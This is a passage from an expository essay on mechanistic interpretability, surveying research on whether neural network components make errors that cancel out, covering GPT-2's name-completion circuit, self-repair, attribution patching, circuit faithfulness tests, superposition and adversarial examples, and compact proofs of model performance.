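The last-digit features also operate outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 helped the model predict 1995 as the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The last-digit path plays a similar part in quite different texts, which is a good reason to credit it with some of the model's success. The explanation the model gave when asked how it had added 36 and 59 deserves less credit, because it was the school method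 of carrying the one, which the researchers did not find in the model's internal workings.

Later work found similar rules in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit, or its remainder after division by a number such as 2.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether a model uses the same neurons when a problem appears in symbols, in Python code or in words. Llama 3 8B correctly solved 97 per cent of multiplications with answers below 1,000 when they were written in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in words, but a small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When the model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of about 50 shared neurons per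 layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in shared neurons, not from separate circuits. Their result shows that the shared neurons carry the answer. But they copied activity from a run on the same numbers, in layers where the network was already forming the answer, so the copied activity may have supplied the right result. The experiment doesn't show whether the failed run had weak support for the right answer, strong support for wrong ones, or support for wrong answers that no longer cancelled out.

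### Whether partial rules are compensating errors

In Anthropic's example, one path estimates the sum as 92, which is 3 too low, and the last-digit path correctly determines that the sum ends in 5. The last-digit path removes the estimate's imprecision without introducing an opposite error. In an idealized version, the network chooses the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate, so any estimate between 90 and 100 gives the exact answer, 95. Correcting the estimate from 92 to 95 therefore leaves the answer unchanged, whereas correcting only one of two compensating errors would have changed it.

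If the first path estimated 89, the answer would be 85, so mistakes in that path should produce answers that are wrong by a multiple of ten. A researcher can predict this from the two paths without finding any errors that cancel.

The partial rules in Nikankin and colleagues' account are also a legitimate division of labour when they apply correctly. For example, a rule that the answer lies between 150 and 180 is correct when the answer is 158, and it would be odd to call the rule mistaken because it doesn't identify the answer by itself. The strictest version of the standard that looks at what a component promotes on its own would still count the rule as faulty, because it promotes 30 wrong answers along with the right one.

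Ablation alone can't distinguish a true partial rule from one of two compensating errors, because removing either lowers accuracy. The researcher also has to check whether the component favoured a wrong answer over the right one on the problem being tested. Rule neurons may well do this sometimes. Nikankin and colleagues matched a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it most strongly overlapped by at least 60 per cent with those the rule covers. A neuron could therefore also fire on problems outside its rule and support wrong answers. Some of these errors could cancel, but the researchers did not test for this.

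Such cancellations are harder to recognize because Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues both located their neurons using problems that the model had solved. These neurons could include a compensating pair, but on solved problems its contributions would look like ordinary support for the right answer. Components that cause failures may be missing, as *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found for a published circuit that completes names.

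### The search for a confirmed case

A convincing example of compensating errors would need two components that are each wrong by a standard independent of their effect on the network. The network would have to give right answers with both active, and wrong answers after a researcher removed or corrected either one alone. No published example seems to meet these conditions inside a single language model. This conclusion is tentative because the literature is large and researchers may describe such a case in other terms.

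The closest candidate comes from speech recognition. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes pairs of attention heads that read the same encoded speech but write their results in nearly opposite directions. If the first head gives a position attention a₁ and the second gives it a₂, the pair acts roughly like one head with attention

a₁ − λa₂,

where λ is the relative strength of the second head. Attention that both heads give to an irrelevant part of the recording can therefore cancel. There is an independent standard here, because the researchers can align the recording with the words and see which positions are relevant. But their interpretation depends on an approximation, namely that the second head writes a scaled and reversed version of what the first would write. One could also regard the second head as a filter that removes noise, in which case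 only the first head makes an error.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that the blocks of neurons in a language model partly reverse what the preceding layer added. According to *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), earlier work found that this reversal emerges during training and grows with the size of the preceding layer's contribution. The reversal alone doesn't show that the preceding layer made a mistake, despite the word "Correct" in the first paper's title. That layer may have added something that the network needed only briefly.

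The clearest evidence of cancelling errors comes from ensembles, groups of neural networks whose predictions are averaged. Every network in an ensemble is trained to predict the same known target, so researchers can measure each network's error directly. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared independent training, in which each network learns to reduce its own error, with joint training, in which the networks learn together to reduce the error of their average.

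For numerical predictions, the squared error of the average obeys an exact rule:

error of the average = average error of the networks − diversity.

Diversity is the average squared distance between the networks' predictions and their mean. Suppose the target is 10 and two networks predict 7 and 13. Each has a squared error of 9, and the diversity is also 9, so the average has no error. Joint training would not correct either network, because their average is already right. Independent training would move each prediction towards 10.

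Jeffares and colleagues found this pattern in jointly trained ensembles on four numerical datasets. The networks' outputs differed from one another far more than their average differed from the target. Some networks' outputs were too high on every example and others' were too low, and subtracting each network's constant bias removed about half the diversity without changing the average. Dropping some of the networks at random sharply raised the error of a jointly trained ensemble but barely changed that of an independently trained one.

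Jointly trained ensembles also did worse on new examples. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, five independently trained networks of one type reached 68.1 per cent accuracy together, compared with 62.7 per cent for five trained jointly. Jeffares and colleagues blame the compensating biases, which they call "learner collusion". But constant biases that add up to zero also cancel on new examples, so they can't explain the loss of accuracy by themselves. Biases that vary with the input could explain it if they cancelled on the training examples but not on new ones. The researchers recognize that such biases may exist, but their experiments don't isolate them.

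## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers looking for errors that cancel need a network whose components they have already mapped in some detail. One candidate is GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) proposes a circuit of 26 of these heads to explain how the model completes a sentence with a name. Some heads in the circuit make the right name less likely, and others take over when researchers remove the heads that normally produce it.

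A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. They generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3 per cent of them, and the margin between the two logits averaged 3.56.

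These figures compare only the two names. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent, since the sentence could also continue with a word such as "the". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent accuracy on the task, probably because it counts any word other than the right name as a mistake.

The proposed circuit follows the simple rule. Three heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Four more detect the repetition in another way, using information from two heads that record which word came before each word. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes three "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

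### Heads that lower the right name and heads in reserve

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by replacing one head's activity with its activity on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the change reach the output without passing through any other attention head. Replacing a name mover's activity reduced the margin. Doing the same to heads 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero) increased it, so these heads normally lower the score of the right name. The researchers called them negative name movers. Like the name movers, they attend to a name, but they lower its score.

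The researchers then removed all three name movers and expected the circuit to fail. The margin fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had begun to copy the right name. The researchers added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names, and two favoured the repeated name.

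### Whether the opposing heads make errors

By the criterion used in the study of parentheses, a component is faulty whenever it favours a wrong answer, so the negative name movers would be faulty on nearly every sentence in this task. Wang and colleagues suggested that these heads might instead help the model hedge. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right nine times in ten. Training penalizes it by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. If it always gives its choice a probability of 99 per cent, its average penalty is 0.47, but at 90 per cent the average is 0.33. A head that lowers the probability of the leading answer can therefore reduce the model's average penalty without changing any of its choices.

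*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined what head 10.7 does in ordinary web text. Early layers often predict that a word already in the text will appear again. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes the model more likely to predict "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this suppression, they kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions. Removing the head entirely made the model's predictions of web text worse on average.

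The head also makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. McDougall and colleagues don't conclude that the head formed for that purpose, since it may have formed to stop naive copying and reduced overconfidence only as a side effect. They also consider whether it offsets a quirk of GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to encode input words and to score possible next words. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in models that use separate matrices.

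In the prompt "All's fair in love and", early layers predict "love" and head 10.7 later suppresses that prediction. The head is correcting an error rather than making a compensating one, because its suppression depends on the prediction. If the early layers stopped predicting "love", the head would have little to suppress, so no opposite error would remain.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the copied name is right, but the head still lowers its score. McDougall and colleagues note that the reduction is too small to change the model's top prediction, so the model's answer doesn't depend on this error. It seems best to regard the error as a side effect of a rule that helps on average.

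### When a component's effects cancel

A component can influence the output directly, by adding to the logits, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total effect as the change in the output when researchers alter a component and let everything after it recompute. The direct effect is the change when they alter the component but hold everything after it at its original activity.

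Suppose component X adds 2 to the margin in favour of the right name, a later component Y responds to X by subtracting 2, and the rest of the network contributes 3.

| Experiment | Rest | X | Y | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 3 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| X removed, Y recomputes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X removed, Y held at its original activity | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Y removed | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

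X has a direct effect of +2 and an indirect effect of −2. Ordinary activation patching and ablation measure the total effect, which is zero (second row), so they miss the contribution shown in the third and fourth rows. If Y doesn't respond to X on another input, the margin will be 5, and a researcher who has dismissed X won't be able to explain why.

Patching needs a separate run of the network for each component, and a 70-billion-parameter model reading 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. Researchers therefore often use a further approximation, attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each component's activity by the output's sensitivity to that activity. The same small-error formula describes how errors in a prediction combine.

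Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching can badly underestimate a component's total effect when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, if component X has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1.9 through component Y, its total effect is 0.1. If the approximation makes the indirect effect 5 per cent too large, at −1.995, the estimated total is 0.005, a twentieth of the true value. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, ignoring any influence that passes through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In a 12-layer network, ignoring Y's layer gives an estimate of 2 for X, which raises the average to about 0.19. That may be enough for researchers to include X among the components they check by actual patching.

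GradDrop doesn't solve the original problem, in which the effects are exactly +2 and −2. It gives X an estimate of about 0.18, but real patching then returns zero and X drops off the list. Kramár and colleagues treat the total effect as the ground truth for their estimates, so for their purposes the zero is correct. A researcher looking for cancellation also needs the direct effect.

They also measured how much effects cancel in a real model, Pythia-12B, as it named the country Barcelona is in. For two of the neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so indirect effects must have offset at least 80 and 90 per cent of the direct effect, respectively. This is good evidence that large effects cancel inside language models, but it doesn't show that the direct or indirect effects were errors.

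The cancellation also tended to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts. Averaging therefore makes the cancellations that vary most between prompts harder to detect.

### How self-repair disguises a cancellation

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They removed one attention layer at a time. This often did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would, even though later layers also lost information they may need. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late layers of neurons that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

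Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so favor networks that still work when this happens.

According to McDougall and colleagues, the two negative heads account for 39 per cent of the self-repair that follows the removal of the name movers in GPT-2 small. These heads have less to suppress when the name movers are no longer copying "Mary". The backup heads work differently, by attending more to a name when the name movers are not copying it.

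Self-repair makes one-sided correction less reliable in a network than in a physical theory. When Schrödinger added wave mechanics but not spin to the theory of hydrogen, nothing else in the theory changed to compensate. Suppose a network scores the right name above the wrong one by a margin of 1, and this margin includes errors of −3 and +3. Removing the component that produces the +3 error should leave a margin of −2 and expose the cancellation. If later components restore 70 per cent of the loss, the margin falls only to 0.1. The network still gives the right answer, and the researcher may conclude that the removed component hardly mattered.

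Holding later components at their original activity prevents the repair, but it also puts the network into a state that may never occur in normal use, with some components responding to an input that others no longer receive. It is therefore worth running the test both with later components held and with them free to respond. If removing a component does much more harm when they are held, either self-repair or a cancellation of the kind between X and Y is occurring.

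### Circuits that match on average

Errors can also cancel in the circuit that researchers propose as an explanation. To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues kept its 26 heads and replaced the activity of every other head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit's average margin differed from the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, so by this measure of faithfulness it achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

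Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative name movers, the backups and three other heads. Its average margin was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the fuller circuit's, even though it lacked heads they knew to be important. This may be because some of the omitted heads raise the margin and others lower it. Restoring only the negative heads should lower the margin, and restoring only the backups should probably raise it, but they don't report either test.

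The researchers did expose the simpler circuit another way, by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. When they removed a whole class of heads, such as the name movers, the model still performed much better than the simpler circuit. The 26-head circuit passed this test and one with heads chosen at random. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging set one head at a time, they found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, nearly the whole original margin. The 26 heads can form about 67 million sets, so the researchers could test only a few, and passing those tests does not guarantee that the circuit would match the model on the rest.

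An average margin can also hide disagreements on single sentences. Suppose the model has margins of 6 and −1 on two sentences, and a circuit has margins of 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful. But its margin is 3 too low on the first sentence and 3 too high on the second, where it gives the right name and the model gives the wrong one. In 2024 Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso searched for inputs on which published circuits diverge from the full model, and found substantial disagreements that average scores had missed. That same year, Joseph Miller and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers replace the parts outside the circuit.

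### Mistakes that the circuit doesn't reproduce

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict one kind of failure. If the model finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, it should make more mistakes when both are repeated. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, compared with only 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated John's name instead. The circuit deserves some credit for this prediction, although the researchers say that someone could have found the same examples without it.

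*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, from September 2026, asks whether circuits also reproduce the mistakes the model makes on ordinary sentences. The researchers compared each circuit's choice of name with the model's, separately for sentences the model got right and sentences it got wrong. Out of 100,000 test sentences the model got 884 wrong. They tested the circuit of Wang and colleagues and three kinds that automated methods had found by selecting individual connections instead of whole heads. With average activity in place of the omitted parts, the results were:

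| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so when the model is wrong and the 26-head circuit disagrees with it, the circuit is right. This happens for about 85 per cent of the model's mistakes. Over all the sentences, the circuit agrees with the model about 98.8 per cent of the time. The rule "always choose the name that appears once" would agree with the model 99.1 per cent of the time, and it uses no information about GPT-2. High overall agreement on this task therefore can't show whether a circuit explains the model or only solves the task.

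The researchers paired each of the model's mistakes with a correct answer whose margin was almost the same size, because the mistakes might mostly be close calls, which any small inaccuracy in a circuit could reverse. The 26-head circuit reproduced 94.9 per cent of these correct answers and 14.8 per cent of the mistakes, a difference that close calls can't explain. For every circuit and every method of replacement they tried on this task, the share reproduced was still higher for correct answers than for mistakes.

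The results on other tasks were more mixed. In one task, a small four-layer model had to complete the documentation of a piece of Python code, and it made mistakes on about a third of the examples. A circuit found by hand reproduced 77.1 per cent of the model's correct answers and 35.8 per cent of its mistakes. A circuit found automatically reproduced 65.6 per cent of the correct answers and 69.4 per cent of the mistakes.

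The researchers also tested three larger models on multiple-choice science questions, and one of them on subtraction. In Google's Gemma, a circuit with 1 per cent of the connections reproduced 80.3 per cent of the correct answers to one set of questions and 54.4 per cent of the mistakes. Mistakes made up 38 per cent of the examples used to find that circuit, so a shortage of mistakes can't be the only reason for the gap. Close calls explain more here than they do for names. In Meta's Llama, on the same questions, a circuit with 2 per cent of the connections reproduced 80.0 per cent of all correct answers, but only 46.7 per cent of the close ones and 54.9 per cent of the mistakes. Some other gaps on the science questions remained after the matching. On subtraction, the researchers could match only 20 of 56 mistakes, too few to draw much of a conclusion from.

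### Restoring the omitted heads

The researchers next tried to make circuits reproduce more mistakes. When they gave mistakes half the total weight during one automated search, agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

Adding omitted heads to the circuit of Wang and colleagues worked much better. The researchers searched all 144 heads at 25 types of position in the sentence and selected 63 head-position combinations. They then froze the enlarged circuit and tested it on 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong. Agreement on the mistakes rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent. On another 5,200 sentences, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the half-point limit the researchers had set.

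Two comparisons help to rule out simpler explanations. Random additions of the same structure reached a median of 29 per cent on the mistakes and at most 41 per cent. Shifting every margin towards the repeated name, by enough to lose the same number of correct answers, reached only 20 per cent. The selected heads therefore carry information about which sentences the model will get wrong.

The researchers also traced how the heads do this. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly chooses Courtney instead of Sara. The added heads bring in information about the object, here a bone, which changes how the S-inhibition heads respond to the repeated name, so the name movers attend more to Courtney and copy her name. Copying this altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 mistakes that the added heads had recovered. Replacing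 the object's contribution with that of "snack" restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 cases. A second influence, through the way early layers process the right name, reproduced 35 of the mistakes on its own.

These experiments show that the original circuit omits influences that matter, but they don't directly show that those influences cancel when the model is right. On those sentences, the omitted heads might do little or push toward the correct name. To test for cancellation, one could restore the heads separately on sentences that the model and the circuit both get right, and check whether some raise the margin a lot while others lower it a lot.

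The enlarged circuit's errors offer some evidence that the original circuit's omissions compensated for each other. Among the sentences that the model gets right, the enlarged circuit agrees with the model on a net 106 fewer, so on at least that many the original circuit gave the right name and the enlarged one gives the wrong name. The full model also contains the added heads but still gives the right name, so something the enlarged circuit leaves out must offset them. On those sentences, the original circuit seems to have been right because it omitted both the added heads and whatever offsets them. The researchers count the lost sentences only as a drawback, so nobody has yet identified what offsets the added heads.

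The paper acknowledges that its detailed study covers only one circuit for one task, and that it has no general method for recovering mistakes without losing correct answers. It treats reproducing a model's mistakes as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, which seems right because a circuit could reach the same wrong name by a different route. The test also covers only mistakes in choosing between the two names, so it leaves out sentences where the model prefers some other word.

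### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Automated methods use faithfulness scores to decide which circuit to keep, so a misleading score can make them discard a better explanation. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a paper from October by largely the same group of researchers, measured how often this happens. They took pairs of circuits of equal size and scored each by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then checked on separate prompts which circuit more often gave the model's answer, mistakes included. (For one task, which involves completing a range of years, they checked accuracy instead.)

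On four tasks with previously studied circuits, including name completion, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on which automated method produced the circuits. These figures come from resampling, in which activity from another prompt replaces the activity of the parts outside the circuit. The researchers also found the problem among circuits they made by swapping components in and out of known ones, so the search methods are not its only cause.

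Many of the reversals were small. The higher-ranked circuit was worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 test prompts with three replacements each give 300 answers, so one point is only three answers, and some pairs may have been nearly equal in quality. But in 144 of about 16,000 comparisons on these tasks, three different scoring formulas all ranked a circuit above one that was at least five points better.

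Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the substitute signals that a circuit's components receive during the test in place of their normal signals from the rest of the network. A circuit may score well because it happens to work well with these substitutes. The researchers selected 100 reversals that had appeared on two separate sets of prompts, and restored some of the model's original signals without changing either circuit. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the better score, and it also worked on prompts they had not used in the search.

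This resembles a one-sided correction applied to the test instead of the circuit. If restoring a few signals removes a circuit's advantage, its high score depended on the substitutes. In some cases, an error in the circuit and a distortion in the test may have cancelled, but the experiment doesn't measure the two separately. The search also allowed up to 50 attempts per case, which might be enough to reverse some correct rankings too. The figure of 96 would be easier to interpret if we knew how often that happens.

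Their standard for the better circuit has a weakness on the name task. It counts agreement with the model's mistakes, but GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in less than 1 per cent of sentences, and they tested each circuit on only 100 prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would reach about 99 per cent agreement and rank near the top, even if it reproduced none of the model's mistakes.

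## Many small errors that usually cancel

The errors in the earlier cases came in pairs or small groups, and each was large enough to notice. A neural network can also contain thousands of individually negligible errors because of how it stores information.

### More features than dimensions

A layer's activity is a list of d numbers, where d is the layer's number of dimensions. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space these numbers define. If all the directions are at right angles, each feature can be read without interference from the others, but the space has room for only d such directions. A network can store many more features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which researchers call superposition.

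Suppose that feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a vector of length one. The layer's activity is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading feature j means projecting this activity onto vⱼ, which gives

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The overlap vᵢ·vⱼ is zero for directions at right angles. The sum is the interference, the unwanted effect of the other features on this one. With three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, each overlap is −0.5. If two of them are active at strength 1, each reads only 0.5.

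Overlaps can be much smaller in a larger space. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.01, positive or negative. If 10,000 other features are active at strength 1 and the signs of their overlaps are random, the total interference is typically about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. If all the contributions have the same sign, the total is about 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

Interference of 1 is as large as the feature being read, so superposition works only when few features are active at once. With 100 active, the interference is typically 0.1 and at most about 1. A network can usually store so many features without much interference because most features are absent from most inputs.

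Individually, these errors don't quite fit the definition of compensating errors, because a disturbance of 0.01 would not spoil a reading, but as groups they do. If half of the 10,000 contributions are positive and half negative, the positive ones add up to 50 and the negative ones to roughly −50, and either group alone would spoil the reading. Removing one group would be a one-sided correction and would expose the cancellation. But a researcher who ablates features one at a time sees changes of only 0.01 and has no reason to suspect a cancellation.

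The overlaps between a network's features stay fixed once training ends, whereas the surveyor's errors are new with each measurement. The randomness comes only from which features an input activates, so anyone who can choose the input can remove the randomness.

### Inputs that align the errors

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would still classify it the same way, but the network classifies it differently. Interference is one possible explanation. Suppose an attacker changes the strength of each of 10,000 features by 0.01, and each feature's overlap with a target feature is 0.01 in size. Each change then moves the reading of the target feature by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and the total is about 0.01. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of the overlap, the total is 1, as if the target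 feature were fully present.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed. The researchers were "hesitant to speculate" about how much this explained adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks stored more features when the features were rarer. Gorton and Lewis then attacked the networks by changing inputs by at most a tenth of the average input's size. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. To test the reverse effect, they trained networks on attacked inputs. These networks became more robust and stored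 fewer features per dimension.

Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a realistic network, so Gorton and Lewis used a substitute measure for ResNet18, an image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for versions of ResNet18 that had been trained to resist attacks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. But the robust networks' activity may vary along fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the features overlap.

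They also found that, as interference predicts, a strong attack built up in many small steps activated more features in the last stage of ResNet18 than ordinary images did (351 compared with 126). A weaker one-step attack activated only 128.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and a network has to choose the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into a narrow layer. They proved that the most efficient attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to

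vᵢ·(w_target − w_source),

where vᵢ is the direction for that evidence and w_target and w_source are the directions from which the network reads the wrong class and the right one. Attacks found by computer search closely matched this formula. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the search follows the network's gradient, which in such a simple network points in nearly the direction the formula gives. Removing the compression was a better test. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Interference also explained when attacks on one network would work on another. When the training data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, 98 per cent of attacks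 transferred, compared with 5 per cent when the data left the arrangement free.

The researchers then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the narrow layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between the ten classes predicted such side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. Overlap between the classes therefore can't be the only weakness, and interference between features in earlier layers may be another.

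Several other explanations compete with superposition. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that many tiny changes to an image add up because networks respond to them almost linearly. The superposition explanation uses the same arithmetic but adds an account of why some directions are more sensitive than others. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. A network learns these patterns, and an attack alters them. When the researchers trained networks on attacked images labelled with the wrong answers the attacks were meant to produce, the networks learned to classify ordinary images correctly.

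If Ilyas and colleagues are right about an attack, the network correctly detects a pattern that is present, and no errors were cancelling beforehand. If interference is responsible, the attack has aligned errors that usually cancel, so the network detects a feature that is absent. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack built from interference would also contain combinations of useful features, which could explain the training result. Stevinson and colleagues regard interference as one cause among several, which seems the safer view because their experiments show that interference can cause adversarial examples but not how much it contributes in an ordinary image classifier.

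### Small circuits that share neurons

Computing with overlapping features is harder than storing them, because each layer passes its errors to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes a way to fit many small circuits into one network by having them share neurons. Only a few circuits are active on any input. Their signals leak into the inactive circuits, and the leakage returns to the active ones as noise one layer later.

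The developers later tested a version of this design with hand-set weights. They put 557 circuits, each needing four neurons per layer, into layers of 1,000 neurons. Without sharing neurons, the circuits would have needed 2,228 per layer. Each active circuit rotated a pair of numbers by a fixed angle at every layer. They balanced the weights so that leakage between circuits averaged zero and didn't build up in one direction.

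They also gave each circuit an on-off signal with a threshold. A signal below 0.25 became 0, and one above 0.75 became 1. The threshold removes small errors, whether positive or negative, without relying on them to cancel, but it fails once the errors are too large.

The average circuit did better than guessing for the first three of five rotations. All 557 circuits beat guessing for two rotations when only one was active, but at least one failed at the first rotation when three were active. Most of the developers' predictions of how fast the errors would grow were good while the errors stayed small. Once leakage pushed the signals of some inactive circuits past 0.25, those circuits began to switch on and add noise, which switched on others. The errors then grew much faster than the developers had predicted, because they had assumed that inactive circuits would stay off.

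*Block structured computation in superposition* simplifies the problem by assuming that exactly one circuit is active, so active circuits can't disturb one another. Wider networks should also leave more room for sharing, since in theory the number of circuits a network can hold grows roughly with the square of its width. Trained language models may not come close to this limit, and the developers suspect that these models rely on fewer, more general circuits.

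### Proofs that allow for the worst case

If errors usually cancel but sometimes align, it would be useful to have a guarantee about how often they align. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether an explanation of a network could provide one. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest number in a list. In the main experiment, each list had four numbers from 0 to 63.

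The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent, but the computation grows so quickly with list length that lists longer than four were impractical.

A good explanation makes a shorter proof possible. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, with each increase of one multiplying the weight by about 3.4, and copies the number with the most weight. Gross and colleagues proved that such a network gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. These contain only the original list's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. The number of cases to check is therefore on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴.

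An even shorter proof uses the fact that numbers well below the maximum receive little attention. It uses the worst case for what the head copies from each of these numbers instead of calculating it exactly. The table gives the average accuracy that each proof guarantees. The networks' real accuracy is the same in every row.

| Proof | Computing operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
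| Check simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Same, without grouping shared terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues call this approach "pessimal ablation". A proof assigns the unexplained parts of the network the most harmful values possible, whereas tests of faithfulness often use their average activity. In the earlier imaginary example, the circuit gives the right answer a logit of 12 and leaves out two components that contribute 3 and −3. If a researcher knows only that neither component contributes more than 3 in either direction, the guaranteed logit is 12 − 6 = 6, because the researcher can't assume that the two contributions cancel.

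A proof can account for a cancellation when the researcher knows its cause. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes −y + z, where y lies between −10 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. Bounding the parts separately gives a lower bound of −10 − 11 = −21, because it allows y to have different values in the two parts. Adding the parts first cancels y and gives the true minimum, −1. Gross and colleagues used a similar method, which accounts for the difference between the last two rows of the table.

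Small errors with no known structure are harder to handle. In these networks, the table of numbers that determines attention is a product of four smaller tables. Nearly all of the product follows one simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, so approximating it by that pattern introduces little error. A shorter proof saves computation by approximating each of the four tables separately and then bounding how the remaining errors might combine. In the real network, these errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but the researchers couldn't show why, so they had to allow for the worst combination. That worst case is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

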